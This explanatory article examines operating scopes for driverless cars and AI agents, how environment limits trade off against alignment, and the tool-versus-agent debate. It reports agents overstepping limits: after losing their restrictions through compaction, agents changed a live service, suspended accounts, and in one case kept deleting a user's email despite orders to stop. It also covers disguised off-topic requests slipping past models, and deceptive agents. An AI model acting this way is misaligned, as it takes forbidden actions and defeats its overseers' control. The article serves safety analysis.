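# Commercial pressure to widen the operating scope of autonomous systems

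## What an operating scope is and how it is limited

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person directing each step. Examples include driverless taxis and AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to take actions over many steps, such as browsing the web, writing code or sending email. Every autonomous system has an operating scope, which is the places and conditions in which it may act, the tools it may use and the tasks it may perform. For example, a taxi might be permitted to carry passengers in one city but not in the next, and an agent might be able to read invoices but not pay them.

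People who build or regulate autonomous systems can make one safer by changing the system or by changing what surrounds it. An environment limit restricts a system's surroundings or access. Alignment is a property of the system itself, the degree to which it does what its principals (the people it acts for) intend, including in situations they did not foresee. Suppose an office asks an agent to free up space on a shared drive. An environment limit might confine the agent to one folder of temporary files, so that it can delete only those files. A well-aligned agent with access to the whole drive would keep the only copy of last year's accounts, even if nobody had mentioned it. The folder limit works whether or not the agent understands what the office wants. But it also prevents the agent from clearing clutter elsewhere on the drive, so someone in the office will eventually ask to have the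 limit removed.

### The operational design domain

Engineers have developed the idea most fully for road vehicles, where they call the operating scope an operational design domain, or ODD. The term comes from J3016, a document by the standards body SAE International that also defines the levels of driving automation. ASAM's *OpenODD Concept Paper 2* quotes the 2018 definition, in which an ODD is the set of operating conditions under which a driving system is "specifically designed to function". These include limits on geography, environment and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road.

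A companion standard, numbered 34503, gives manufacturers a common way to write such a domain down. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023) sorts the conditions into three groups:

- **Scenery** covers whatever stays in one place: zones, road types, lanes, junctions, signs, road surfaces, temporary roadworks.
- **Environmental conditions** are weather, airborne particles, light and data connectivity.
- **Dynamic elements** are the things that move, meaning other road users and the vehicle itself, including its speed.

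The entries can be very specific. If a system can handle only light rain, below 2.5 millimetres an hour, its domain should state that figure. Conditions can also depend on one another. For example, a car may be limited to 70 km/h on a dry road and 40 km/h on a wet one. Under the standard, the manufacturer chooses the boundary, and the definition may widen or narrow during development.

Regulators are starting to require this kind of description. A United Nations vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) summarizes the draft, which required manufacturers to describe a system's geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting and surrounding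 traffic.

### What happens at the edge

Limits on a vehicle's operating scope protect people only if the vehicle responds to them. The University of York's guidance, *Defining the operating environment*, asks developers to demonstrate that the vehicle drives safely within the defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. *Automated Vehicle Recommendations for Texas* (Chin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares the operating domain to a safety checklist that the car must keep completing to continue driving, and if it fails an item, it pulls over.

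The system compares the conditions around it with the defined domain in near real time. ISO calls for it to forecast an approaching boundary early enough to act, since detecting ice after the car has begun to slide is too late. The system can then hand over to a person, continue in a reduced mode (more slowly, for instance), or enter what engineers call a minimal risk condition.

How much a driving system must handle alone when a trip cannot or should not continue depends on its level of automation. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO and SAE International, 2021) defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash in that situation. A Level 3 system may ask a human to take over, and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the human gets ready. A Level 4 system, the kind in a driverless taxi, must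 reach the safe stop on its own. In the taxonomy's example, a Level 4 car that has a failure in a city centre turns on its hazard lights, moves to the shoulder, parks and calls for assistance.

The same taxonomy also accepts a stop in the car's current path of travel. A commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) describes a hypothetical car that loses key sensors when it hits a deer. It can no longer detect whether the way to the shoulder is clear, so it stops in a live traffic lane. That may be the best it can do with damaged sensors, but a fully working system in the same car on the same road would have reached the shoulder. The commentary proposes separate names for the stop a system can achieve and the stop people should expect of it, because otherwise a system meets the standard by doing whatever it is able to do.

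As the deer case shows, limits on a car's environment rely on the car to recognise the boundary and behave sensibly once there, so some of the safety still has to come from the system. A locked gate at the end of a private test track doesn't depend on the car at all, but few commercial services can run in a closed area.

### A real domain, as filed

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In California, two agencies regulate the company. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether and where driverless cars may use public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may charge passengers. A manufacturer names the operating domain in its application to the DMV. According to the Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), the manufacturer may not enlarge the area until the DMV approves the change.

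Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), which the company sent to the commission that January, sets out the domain that the DMV had approved two months earlier:

| Condition | Terms in Waymo's filing |
|---|---|
| Roads | Freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots, driveways |
| Speed | All speed limits |
| Weather | All rain and fog; no driverless operation with widespread snow or ice on the road |
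| Time | All hours of day and night |
| Area | Mapped parts of Northern and Southern California, including San Diego and Sacramento |

These terms are loose compared with ISO's long list of attributes. Only the map and snow limits exclude much, and the statement has no separate entry for traffic density or types of road user. According to the filing, a car that meets conditions outside its parameters can reach a minimal risk condition. The car chooses a place to pull over by weighing the safety of riders and others, parking law and likely congestion, using live sensor data and detailed three-dimensional maps.

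According to the filing, Waymo may also change the operating parameters of some or all of its cars at various times, for example by keeping them away from certain road features or off the road in certain weather. The filed domain is therefore an outer limit, and the company can run its cars within tighter limits and loosen them again, up to the filed domain, whenever it chooses.

### Bounded surroundings can still be open

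A map restricts where an autonomous car goes but does much less to restrict what it meets there, such as a burst water main, a street party, or a police officer waving traffic the wrong way round a junction. Open-world deployment means using a system in surroundings where nobody can list in advance the situations it will face. Public roads and the live internet are the standard examples. A robot arm that handles the same part all day in a fenced factory cell is close to the opposite extreme.

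ISO distinguishes the operational design domain (ODD), which specifies the conditions a system can handle, from the "target operational domain", the real conditions where it is meant to run. ISO warns that in all practical cases an ODD definition will not cover every attribute or occurrence of the target domain, so it asks for fallback manoeuvres. Waymo also keeps a remote assistance team that supplies information and suggestions when a car needs help interpreting a scene.

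Shrinking the service area from a state to a single district reduces the number of surprises, probably by a great deal. But even a narrow scope is not a closed world, because people in the district can still act unpredictably.

### The same limits for software agents

An AI agent's closest equivalent to a service area is its set of tools, the software through which it acts, such as a web browser, a terminal for running commands, or an email account. An agent with only a calculator can do little harm. File permissions determine which documents it can read and which it can change. Network rules may block its internet access, restrict it to a short list of sites, or let it visit any site. A spending cap limits what it can buy, and a time limit stops it after a set period. Developers can also add permission prompts, requests for a person to approve a single action before the agent takes it.

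These limits combine, as limits on weather and speed do for vehicles. An agent might be allowed to read any file but change only those in one project, or it might need approval to spend more than ten dollars. How an agent should stop safely is less settled. A halted agent does not block traffic, but one that runs out of time halfway through moving a company's records may leave them in a worse state than if it had never started.

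Le Houx (2026), in *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments*, borrows the term "operational design domain" from road vehicles and proposes such domains for AI systems that run X-ray and similar experiments at large shared laboratories. Visiting scientists there may have only 48 to 96 hours with the instrument, and a wrong movement can wreck costly equipment. At the middle level of the scheme, the agent picks out promising features of a sample and steers the scan towards them, within set environmental, physical and safety parameters. If the incoming data fall outside the range in which its model is reliable, or if its calculations lag too far behind the physical process, control reverts at once to a scientist, as it would to the driver in a car. Unlike a limit on where a car may drive, this boundary cannot be drawn on a map, because it depends partly on the model's own confidence.

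### Autonomy and scope are separate dials

How much a system does on its own is different from how wide a range of settings or subjects it covers, though discussions of autonomous systems often conflate the two. A driverless taxi makes every turn and braking decision without a driver, but only within its approved area. A chatbot that only gives advice can discuss subjects as varied as tax law, plumbing and Portuguese verbs, but it leaves every action to the user. Writers on AI safety call this kind of system tool AI.

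Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, make much the same distinction for software. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They define agency as the capacity to form an intention and act on it, which a developer can restrict by restricting the agent's tools. In their example, an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background, processing sums that nobody checks, has low agency and high autonomy. Another agent that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. Their scale has five levels of autonomy, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A developer can move an agent along this scale without changing its model, tools or surroundings.

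On this account, a permission prompt lowers an agent's autonomy without narrowing its scope, which may be very wide. If the user switches the prompt off, the agent has access to the same tools and folders as before, but it can now use them without anyone checking first.

The driving levels combine autonomy and operating scope, which may be one reason people confuse the two. Moving from Level 3 to Level 4 changes who must bring the car to safety, which is a change in autonomy. Moving from Level 4 to Level 5 removes the limits on the car's operating domain but doesn't change how much help it needs. People who speak of "more autonomous" cars may mean either change. For a company selling rides, the step from Level 4 to Level 5 mostly affects how many places it can sell them in.

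### Leaving the scope and widening it

A system can end up in unfamiliar conditions by accident, such as when snow starts to settle during a trip or an agent follows a link to a site its developers never meant it to visit. Engineers treat this as a failure of detection or prevention, which the monitoring and fallback rules described above are meant to handle.

A company can also move the boundary. When the DMV approved Waymo's larger domain on 21 November 2025, streets in San Diego that had been outside the company's deployment area became part of it, though the streets themselves had not changed. A car driving there would no longer register that it had left its permitted area. Monitoring in the vehicle cannot catch this kind of change, because the vehicle checks its surroundings against whatever boundary its owner has given it.

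Widening the operating scope is a normal part of the business and often reasonable. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution TL-19144* records that Waymo proposed in its 2022 application to serve San Francisco and part of San Mateo County. A company that has driven safely in one city has some grounds for trying another, and Waymo describes a validation process that it completes before it runs cars without a driver in any new area. But the company that judges whether the evidence is good enough also collects the fares, so commercial pressure acts on its judgement. This can happen even at a company whose cars have never operated outside their scope.

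## When a limited environment can stand in for alignment

When a company widens a system's operating scope, it gives up some of the protection that the old limit provided. How much it loses depends on how much of the safety came from the limit rather than from the system itself. The substitution claim is that a tight enough limit on the environment makes stronger alignment unnecessary. This is plainly true in extreme cases. A chess program that can only output moves does not need to understand human intentions to be harmless. The disagreement is over whether the claim also holds for systems that do useful work among people.

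Whether alignment is unnecessary also depends on the harm in question. In the essay *Option control*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers an AI that has no option with a real chance of leading to a takeover. Its motivations then don't matter for avoiding takeover, though they still matter for other goals. The same reasoning applies to smaller harms. However badly its developers trained it, an agent that is unable to send money can't send any to a fraudster, but it can still book a meeting on the wrong day.

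To make a usable claim that a limited environment can stand in for alignment, we have to specify the system, the harm and how much of that harm is tolerable. The claim holds if some limit on the environment keeps the expected harm below that amount without changing the system's alignment.

### Exposure, failure rate and severity

The expected harm from one task is a sum over the kinds of situation the system may meet:

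Expected harm = Σ (exposure × failure rate × severity)

Exposure is the share of tasks that involve a given kind of situation. The failure rate is how often the system fails in that situation, and severity is how much harm each failure does.

Reliability engineers weight a system's failures by how likely each input is in use, and they call this set of weights an operational profile. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) defines a network's probability of failure as the sum of these weights over the inputs it gets wrong. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) divides the possible inputs into small cells, estimates how robust a classifier is in each cell, and combines the estimates according to the profile. Multiplying the probability of failure by its severity gives the expected harm. *X-Risk Analysis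 for AI Research* (2022) has a related equation, in which risk is vulnerability times exposure times hazard, and it describes alignment research as reducing the hazards that come from the model itself.

Limiting a system's environment reduces how often it encounters a given kind of situation, while better alignment or greater competence reduces how often it fails there. Harm from that kind of situation is proportional to the product of these two rates, so halving either one halves the harm. The claim that a limited environment can stand in for alignment rests on this relationship.

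Suppose an office agent fails once in a million familiar tasks and once in a thousand unfamiliar ones, and every failure is equally bad. If 5% of its tasks are unfamiliar, then in a million tasks it fails about once on the 950,000 familiar ones and 50 times on the 50,000 unfamiliar ones. The office then restricts the agent so that only 0.1% of its tasks are unfamiliar.

| Setup | Unfamiliar share | Failure rate on unfamiliar tasks | Failures per million tasks |
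|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 5% | 1 in 1,000 | about 51 |
| Tight limit | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | about 2 |
| Better system, no limit | 5% | about 1 in 48,000 | about 2 |

The limit cuts failures about 25-fold. To get the same reduction without it, developers would have to make the agent about 48 times less likely to fail on unfamiliar tasks. An administrator might set the limit in an afternoon, but improving the agent that much could take a long research project with no guarantee of success.

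However, about half of the remaining failures come from familiar tasks, so excluding every unfamiliar task would still leave one failure per million. The limit also doesn't change the agent itself, so if the office let unfamiliar work rise back to 5%, the 51 failures would return. The improved system in the last row would keep its advantage.

The assumption that all failures are equally severe is generous. The limit might fail to exclude one rare kind of situation that comes up once in 100,000 tasks. If the agent fails in it one time in ten, and each failure does 100 times the ordinary harm, it adds 100 units of harm per million tasks with or without the limit. The limit then reduces total harm only from about 151 units to 102, or by about a third. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Assured Autonomy* that rare situations like this can dominate the total cost of high-stakes operations,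 which makes average performance a weak guide.

Anyone who relies on a limit therefore has to assess what remains inside it. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) considers this assessment intractable for a general-purpose model with no stated scope, because the model has too many possible applications, each with its own risks. Khlaaf proposes borrowing the operational design domain from road vehicles. A stated scope excludes some situations and gives assessors a shorter list of the rest.

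### Detecting the boundary

In the office example, the limit has to block about 98% of the unfamiliar tasks. Some limits require no judgement, such as a file server that rejects changes. But applying an instruction like "answer only questions about staff benefits" requires interpreting each request, and often only the model itself does that.

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models keep to an assigned job. The researchers wrote instructions that turned each model into 21 single-purpose agents, such as a bank helper and a medical scheduler, then asked each agent questions outside its job. Some questions were plainly off-topic, while a second model reworded others to look like part of the job without changing their content.

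| Model | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised ones refused | Legitimate questions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.9% | 99.2% | 94.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95.1% | 95.2% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.4% | 63.4% | 99.1% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 69.7% | 4.2% | 99.6% |

Their developers have since released newer models, so these figures apply to 2025. They still show how much less a limit helps when some requests get past it. If every unfamiliar request to the office agent were disguised and the agent turned away 63% of them, failures would fall from 51 per million to about 20, compared with two if it turned them all away.

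Lei and colleagues call this ability operational safety and treat it as an alignment problem. This is a problem for the claim that a limited environment can substitute for alignment, because a limit that the model itself has to recognise and follow is only as reliable as the model. As Dai and colleagues put it, prompts are not enforceable constraints. In the formula, a rule written in a prompt mostly lowers the failure rate and leaves exposure unchanged.

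Cars face a similar difficulty. According to *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021), a vehicle should monitor its operational design domain and also check at all times that its situation is equivalent to one its developers have tested. A car could pass the first check but fail the second if the street, weather and hour were all permitted but a film crew had painted false lane markings on the road.

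An undetected crossing also leaves the operator without a tested failure rate to put into the formula. According to *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), acting outside the certified domain invalidates every guarantee that depends on that domain, however capable the system is. Its example is a robot that could physically get through a crowded hospital corridor at hours when hospital policy bars it from being there.

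### Surroundings that change

Suppose a hospital confines a delivery robot to a basement corridor that only staff use, and the robot works there for six months without an accident. Then a pipe bursts upstairs and the hospital moves a children's waiting room into the basement. The robot is still within its limit, but its safety record comes from a time when only staff used the corridor. Software agents can have the same problem. For example, an agent with permission to share anything in a folder could share payroll files if a new employee starts saving them there.

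A limited environment can stand in for alignment only if conditions inside it stay roughly as they were when someone judged the limits tight enough. A factory owner can keep conditions stable in a fenced robot cell by controlling what goes in. Nobody has that control over a city street, and driverless taxis have driven into construction zones inside their approved operating domains.

Even in an unchanged environment, a vehicle can still meet unexpected situations. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) describes the domain itself as having a long tail of rare cases, which may be missing from developers' training and test data. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) accepts that a deployed vehicle's safety requirements will have gaps, and calls for managing those gaps proactively and making updates throughout the vehicle's life. It points to UL 4600,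 a safety standard for autonomous products, which requires companies to track safety indicators and use field feedback to find new risks. Relying on an environment limit on an open road therefore takes continuing work, and a company that stops measuring may not notice when the limit no longer protects against the risks.

### Acting across the boundary

A limit restricts what a system does directly, but the system's output can still have effects elsewhere. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) argue that the less opportunity people have to correct an agent's errors, the narrower its reach must be. For example, they describe an agent that scans new legislation around the clock and posts briefings on an internal dashboard. It can read outside sources but cannot change official records, so they consider it viable with almost no supervision, even under strict compliance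 rules.

The claim that a limited environment can substitute for alignment is most plausible here, and it mostly holds. But an agent can still do damage through the people who use its output. A lawyer might rely on a briefing that leaves out a filing deadline. An engineer might take code written by an agent with no internet access and run it on a connected machine, where the code can do things that the agent could not.

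People setting a limit can block only the strategies they have thought of. In a later essay, *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, Carlsmith says the central difficulty in restricting dangerous options is that an AI may find strategies humans could not have generated in advance or could not detect. This is probably a remote concern for today's invoice-reading agent, but it grows with capability, so the same limit may be tight enough for one model and too loose for its successor.

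### Losing track of the boundary

An agent can also cross a boundary because it has lost the instruction that set the boundary. When an agent's history grows too long for the model to process, its software often replaces the history with a summary, a step called compaction. The summary may include the goal but omit the restrictions.

*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues at Tencent's Zhuque Lab, 2026) tested five models on simulated office and technical work in 16 domains, including email, procurement, refunds and database operations. Every task was legitimate, no one tried to trick the agent, and it could always finish or stop in a permitted way. The researchers varied whether the agent was under pressure such as a deadline, whether it could still see its restrictions, and whether the software offered a tool that would break them. They counted a loss of control only when an unauthorised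 action changed the simulated environment.

The study covers 1,800 runs, which the paper calls trajectories. The first 1,200 tried all eight combinations of the three factors in six domains:

| Restrictions visible to the agent | Forbidden action available | Runs with loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0% |
| No | No | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | 9.33% |
| No | Yes | 55% |

Pressure had a much smaller effect, raising the overall rate from 14.5% to 17.7%. The team then ran the most dangerous combination, with pressure, missing restrictions and an available forbidden action, 250 times in the ten remaining domains. Agents lost control in 62% of those runs. When the researchers restored the restrictions and changed nothing else, the rate in another 250 runs was zero. The last 100 runs covered four of the ten domains and used summaries that kept the restrictions. Again, no agent lost control.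 The rate in the same four domains was 87% when the restrictions were left out, so compaction itself did no harm.

In one task, the operator asked an agent to plan, but not carry out, the return of a failed service to an earlier version. If a preliminary check failed, the agent had to wait for the person in charge of the release. The summary mentioned the goal and the available earlier version but left out the order to wait. In all 25 runs with that summary, an agent changed the live service.

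The two zeros in the table follow from the study's definitions, since an agent cannot carry out an action that its software does not offer. This is the advantage of limiting the environment, and the limit worked for all five models, under pressure, and after they had lost their instructions. Written restrictions were less dependable. They always held in the ten later domains but failed in more than 9% of runs in the first six, even though the agent could see them.

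Ying and colleagues removed the restrictions on purpose, so their rates do not measure how often ordinary compaction loses them, but it does happen. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Summer Yue, who asked an assistant called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until told. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction to wait, and the agent began clearing out the inbox and continued despite repeated orders to stop. If the agent had only had permission to read the mail, it could not have archived or deleted anything even after losing the instruction.

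### Why a narrow scope still needs some alignment

Taking away every tool that could do harm would also take away useful ones, because a harmful action is often a useful one done at the wrong moment or to the wrong person. A refund agent, for example, has to be able to issue refunds. A spending cap can limit the loss from each mistake to 50 dollars, but it doesn't stop the agent from refunding dishonest customers.

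*The Missing Boundary* describes a case in which an operator asked an agent for a recommendation on a group of abusive accounts and told it not to suspend any of them. After the summary dropped that order, hy4-preview still asked the policy lead for approval, while deepseek-v4-flash suspended five accounts. Across the ten later domains, with the restrictions missing, the rate of lost control ranged from 30% for hy4-preview to 92% for the worst of the five models. The tools and surroundings were identical, so the difference came from the models. In practice, a large part of alignment is checking before taking a drastic step that nobody has mentioned.

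*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examines how far fixed rules can replace this kind of judgement. It reviews the safety and security requirements for three agents: an airline booking assistant, a voice assistant in a car, and an assistant for medical records. Ordinary code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74%), most of them with a simple check, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer before cancelling it. The requirements it could not enforce included not making up information, keeping to a suitable tone, and deciding whether a customer had "explicitly" asked for compensation. For the medical assistant, whose requirements came mostly from a language model, code could enforce only 34 of 57.

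These agents also had narrow jobs, which made it possible to write down their rules. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 safety and security benchmarks for agents and found five with checkable rules that applied across all of an agent's tasks. All five were for specialised agents, and none of the 55 for general-purpose agents had such rules. So as a company widens an agent's scope, code can probably enforce a smaller share of the requirements, and the company depends more on alignment just as it loosens the limits.

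Alignment can't stand in for a limited environment either. Khlaaf objects to treating alignment as a form of safety, because a system can do exactly what its makers intend and still harm other people. For example, a debt-collection agent might telephone people at three in the morning because its owner wants results. Blocking night-time calls would help the people it wakes, while aligning the agent better with its owner would not.

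### Whether limits reduce usefulness

People who push to loosen a limit assume that it makes the system less useful. Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, tested this assumption with an assistant in a working business application for managing clients. Their system gives each action a typed contract that defines what information the action needs, who may perform it and what the software must check first. The assistant sees only the actions its current user may take, has to ask when a request is ambiguous, and waits for approval before sensitive work. They ran 25 scenarios once with these limits and once with most of them switched off.

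| Measure | With limits | Most limits off |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Unsafe actions carried out | 0 | 2 |
| Average time per routine action | about 6 seconds | about 4.5 seconds |
| Tasks needing further human input | 8 of 25 | 0 of 25 |

The limited assistant was about a third slower per action but finished more of the work, largely because it received more informative error messages. When a user asked for a new client record without giving contact details, the limited version learned which fields were missing and asked for them. The version without limits got a general failure message and guessed, succeeding on its third attempt. Another user asked to update John's phone number when three clients had that name. The limited version listed all three, while the other changed the wrong client's number and reported success. The application's own security checks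 allowed the change because the user had permission to make it and the request was correctly formatted.

The system's designers ran this small study, which tested one application with one trial per scenario and used GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model. They chose many of the scenarios to provoke failures, which favours the version with safeguards. Human help also explains part of the gain, and approval steps limit autonomy rather than scope, so the result can't be attributed to environment limits alone.

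Hong and colleagues offer a better-controlled comparison, because their limits were mostly automatic checks. Between 20% and 78% of runs without the checks broke a rule that code could have enforced, and no run with them did. When the agents used GPT-5, the checks were associated with a rise in task success from 59% to 72% for the car assistant and from 59% to 67% for the medical one. The airline assistant's rise from 68% to 70% was too small to distinguish from chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that a blocked agent learns why its action failed and tries a permitted one, whereas an unblocked agent would have finished with the wrong result.

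Together, the two studies are fairly good evidence that limits don't always reduce value. But in both studies, the limited and unlimited agents had the same jobs, and the limits ruled out bad ways of doing them. A limit on operating scope also rules out whole jobs, such as driving to a city outside the map or paying an invoice that the agent may only read. Neither study measured the value of this lost work, which is the main concern of those who argue that restricted AI is uncompetitive.

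## The argument that tools lose to agents

The idea that restricted AI can't compete developed in a debate about tool AI, which can only advise people. The debate began before anyone had built a general-purpose agent, so both sides argued from chess programs, trading software and maps.

### Karnofsky's proposal

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, discussed his doubts about the Singularity Institute with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported it. Karnofsky and Tallinn published the conversation and the emails that followed as *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (2011). The institute, a research charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, expected a machine much more intelligent than people to pursue goals of its own, so giving it the right goals would be vital. Karnofsky suggested that such a machine might instead work like Google Maps, which proposes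 a route to the user's destination. The user can ignore the route or ask for another. The program doesn't drive the car, and Karnofsky thought no reasonable person would be tempted to connect the two.

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) defined the difference between tools and agents. Both start by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given a set of data. A tool then summarizes the calculation for its user, including the action's likely effects, whereas an agent carries the action out. Karnofsky argued that in nearly all existing software a programmer could keep the calculation and leave out the execution. He expected the same of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task at least as well as a person.

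In Karnofsky's account, a tool has no goal it could serve by deceiving its user, so people could examine its reasoning and test it safely. Even in the original proposal, he allowed that a tool might gradually get more freedom to collect data, with people skipping particular review steps once the process had proved reliable.

In May 2011, Tallinn wrote that if several groups had such systems, competition would put each under pressure to cut the time its system spent waiting for a person. Karnofsky agreed but thought this hardly mattered, because the first reckless owner could probably take control of the world just by following the system's advice. A month later he added that people wait until they are very confident that software is safe before connecting it to something that acts, a prediction on which the whole proposal depends.

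Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, replied that most software already acts without human approval. *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* gives the examples of a computer reallocating its memory and a car adjusting its fuel mix. People notice the few programs that require their input, but in most cases providing it would take too much effort or add too little. Yudkowsky also doubted that a tool's advice would be safe. If a program outputs a DNA sequence for a protein meant to cure cancer, nobody can tell by reading the sequence whether the protein will fold as predicted. The user has to trust the program, so requiring approval adds delay without catching many errors.

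### Human approval as a bottleneck

A few years later, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen made a fuller case against tool AI in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern argues that agents are better than tools at acting, and that the freedom to act also makes them better at learning and at answering questions. Users will therefore prefer agents, and people who keep to tools will lose to rivals who don't. The "want" in the title refers figuratively to this pressure. If Gwern is right, a world with only tools lasts only as long as everyone turns down the advantage of using agents.

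The argument about acting relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about the gain from speeding up part of a process. If a person's work takes up a share *h* of the total time, and everything else becomes *k* times faster, then:

Overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / k)

Suppose a job takes ten hours, one of which is human approval, and an AI does the other nine hours of work 100 times faster, in about five minutes. The job now takes about 65 minutes, 60 of them spent on approval, so it is roughly nine times faster. Even an infinitely fast AI could not make the job more than ten times faster.

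The same formula shows how much a firm would gain by dropping the approval step:

| Speed of the AI's part | Overall speed-up with approval | Overall speed-up without approval | Gain from dropping approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1× | 1.1× | 1.1× |
| 10 times faster | 5.3× | 11× | 2.1× |
| 100 times faster | 9.2× | 111× | 12× |
| 1,000 times faster | 9.9× | 1,111× | 112× |

At first, dropping the approval step saves one hour in ten, and a cautious firm might well keep it. If the AI becomes 1,000 times faster and approval takes as long as before, a firm without approval finishes jobs 112 times as fast as a firm that keeps it. This is the strongest part of Gwern's argument, because keeping approval puts a firm further behind as AI gets faster, even if no one becomes more reckless.

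Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second. If a person accounted for half the delay in each decision, speeding up the program could at most double the speed of decisions. No profitable firm can accept that limit, so firms keep people out of most decisions. As a result, when a program goes wrong, losses can mount before anyone understands the fault.

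Approval limits the gain less in other kinds of work. The calculation assumes that a person approves every job, one after another. If the firm checks only one job in ten, approval takes an average of six minutes per job, and an AI that is 100 times faster gives a 53-fold gain instead of a nine-fold one. The firm could also pay more approvers to work side by side, so that more jobs get finished. Sometimes another step takes much longer than either the AI's work or the approval. Gwern mentions a tool that picks out promising drugs for doctors to test on patients. A trial can take years, so an extra day for a chemist to review the list would make almost no difference.

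Gwern also argues that human checks eventually cause more errors than they prevent. In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, human players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From around 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click. People who mostly approve a machine's choices also lose the skill they need to judge them, much as drivers do when they follow GPS directions.

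Chess may be a poor guide to office work, though. A chess program has the full position, but a payments agent may have no record that a supplier rang this morning to withdraw an invoice. In Sohail and Haider's small trial, the assistant that stopped to ask for missing details finished more tasks than the one that guessed. Human input can be worth the delay when the person has information the system lacks.

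### Whether acting makes a system more intelligent

Gwern makes the more surprising claim that tools will be worse than agents even at giving advice. His short proof is that an agent can behave exactly like a tool by only communicating, so it can match the tool where action is useless and beat it where action helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting. Gwern accepts that someone could grant this and still think the best tools are as intelligent as the best agents.

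The rest of his case is mostly examples of systems that learn faster by choosing what to learn from. A program with 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat gains little from another dog, so it learns faster if it can ask for cats. A robot arm that moves at random may never grip anything, but one that tries its best guess and adjusts can improve. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, reached professional level by learning to predict human moves, then became better than any human by playing against itself.

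However, many of these examples involve "action" only in a broad sense. In Gwern's usage, a neural network acts when it chooses which part of an image to examine, how long to compute, or which examples to train on. None of these choices gives it access to outside systems, such as a user's email. A company could let a system make all of them, and let it practise in a simulator, but still sell it as a tool that only answers questions. The examples are good evidence for letting systems act during training, but weaker evidence for letting them act in the world.

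The computer scientist Boaz Barak disagrees with Gwern about where a model's intelligence comes from. Barak accepts that agents are useful and doesn't insist that a person approve everything they do. He sees tools and agents as specializing in different things more than competing. A large language model gets most of its ability by predicting the next word in a fixed body of text, and it could take far fewer training steps if it had to act and wait for a result each time. Barak estimated that prediction took 99.9% of the computation for models like GPT-3.5, and that light further training then turned them into useful chatbots. On this account, an agent is a thin adaptation of an intelligent tool.

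This is a good answer to the claim that tools must be less intelligent, but it gives little reason to expect restraint. If the layer that makes an agent is thin, anyone with access to the underlying model can easily add it. Developers have also come to rely much more on reinforcement learning, in which a system acts and learns from rewards, so the 99.9% figure is probably out of date for the leading models.

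Reinforcement learning also helped change Karnofsky's mind. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he wrote that it might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. He had also come to think that people would find it extremely hard to see how modern networks reach their answers, which removed one of the main attractions of a tool. He didn't give up on tool AI, but he thought it more likely to be infeasible than he had before.

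Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, still favours systems that do not act. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose one such system, a "Scientist AI" that would help human researchers, including those who study AI safety. Experiments have already shown agents deceiving people and pursuing goals that their operators never specified, so Bengio and his colleagues argue that, as a precaution, developers should look for something useful that doesn't carry these risks.

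Bengio and his colleagues also suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail on agents that other people build anyway. In that role it doesn't have to compete with agents, because a company could sell an agent and use Scientist AI to check its actions. A slow automatic checker would delay an agent's work just as a slow person does, but engineers can speed up software, so the gap in the table above need not keep growing.

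### What users choose

Gwern thinks people want results and accept advice only as a substitute. Someone who asks for driving directions wants to arrive without having to drive. He also doubts that Google Maps is still just a tool. Google is presumably always testing changes to the service to increase its use, and drivers who follow the routes alter the traffic that the service then measures. Gwern calls it a "secret agent" that pursues traffic and advertising revenue through its users.

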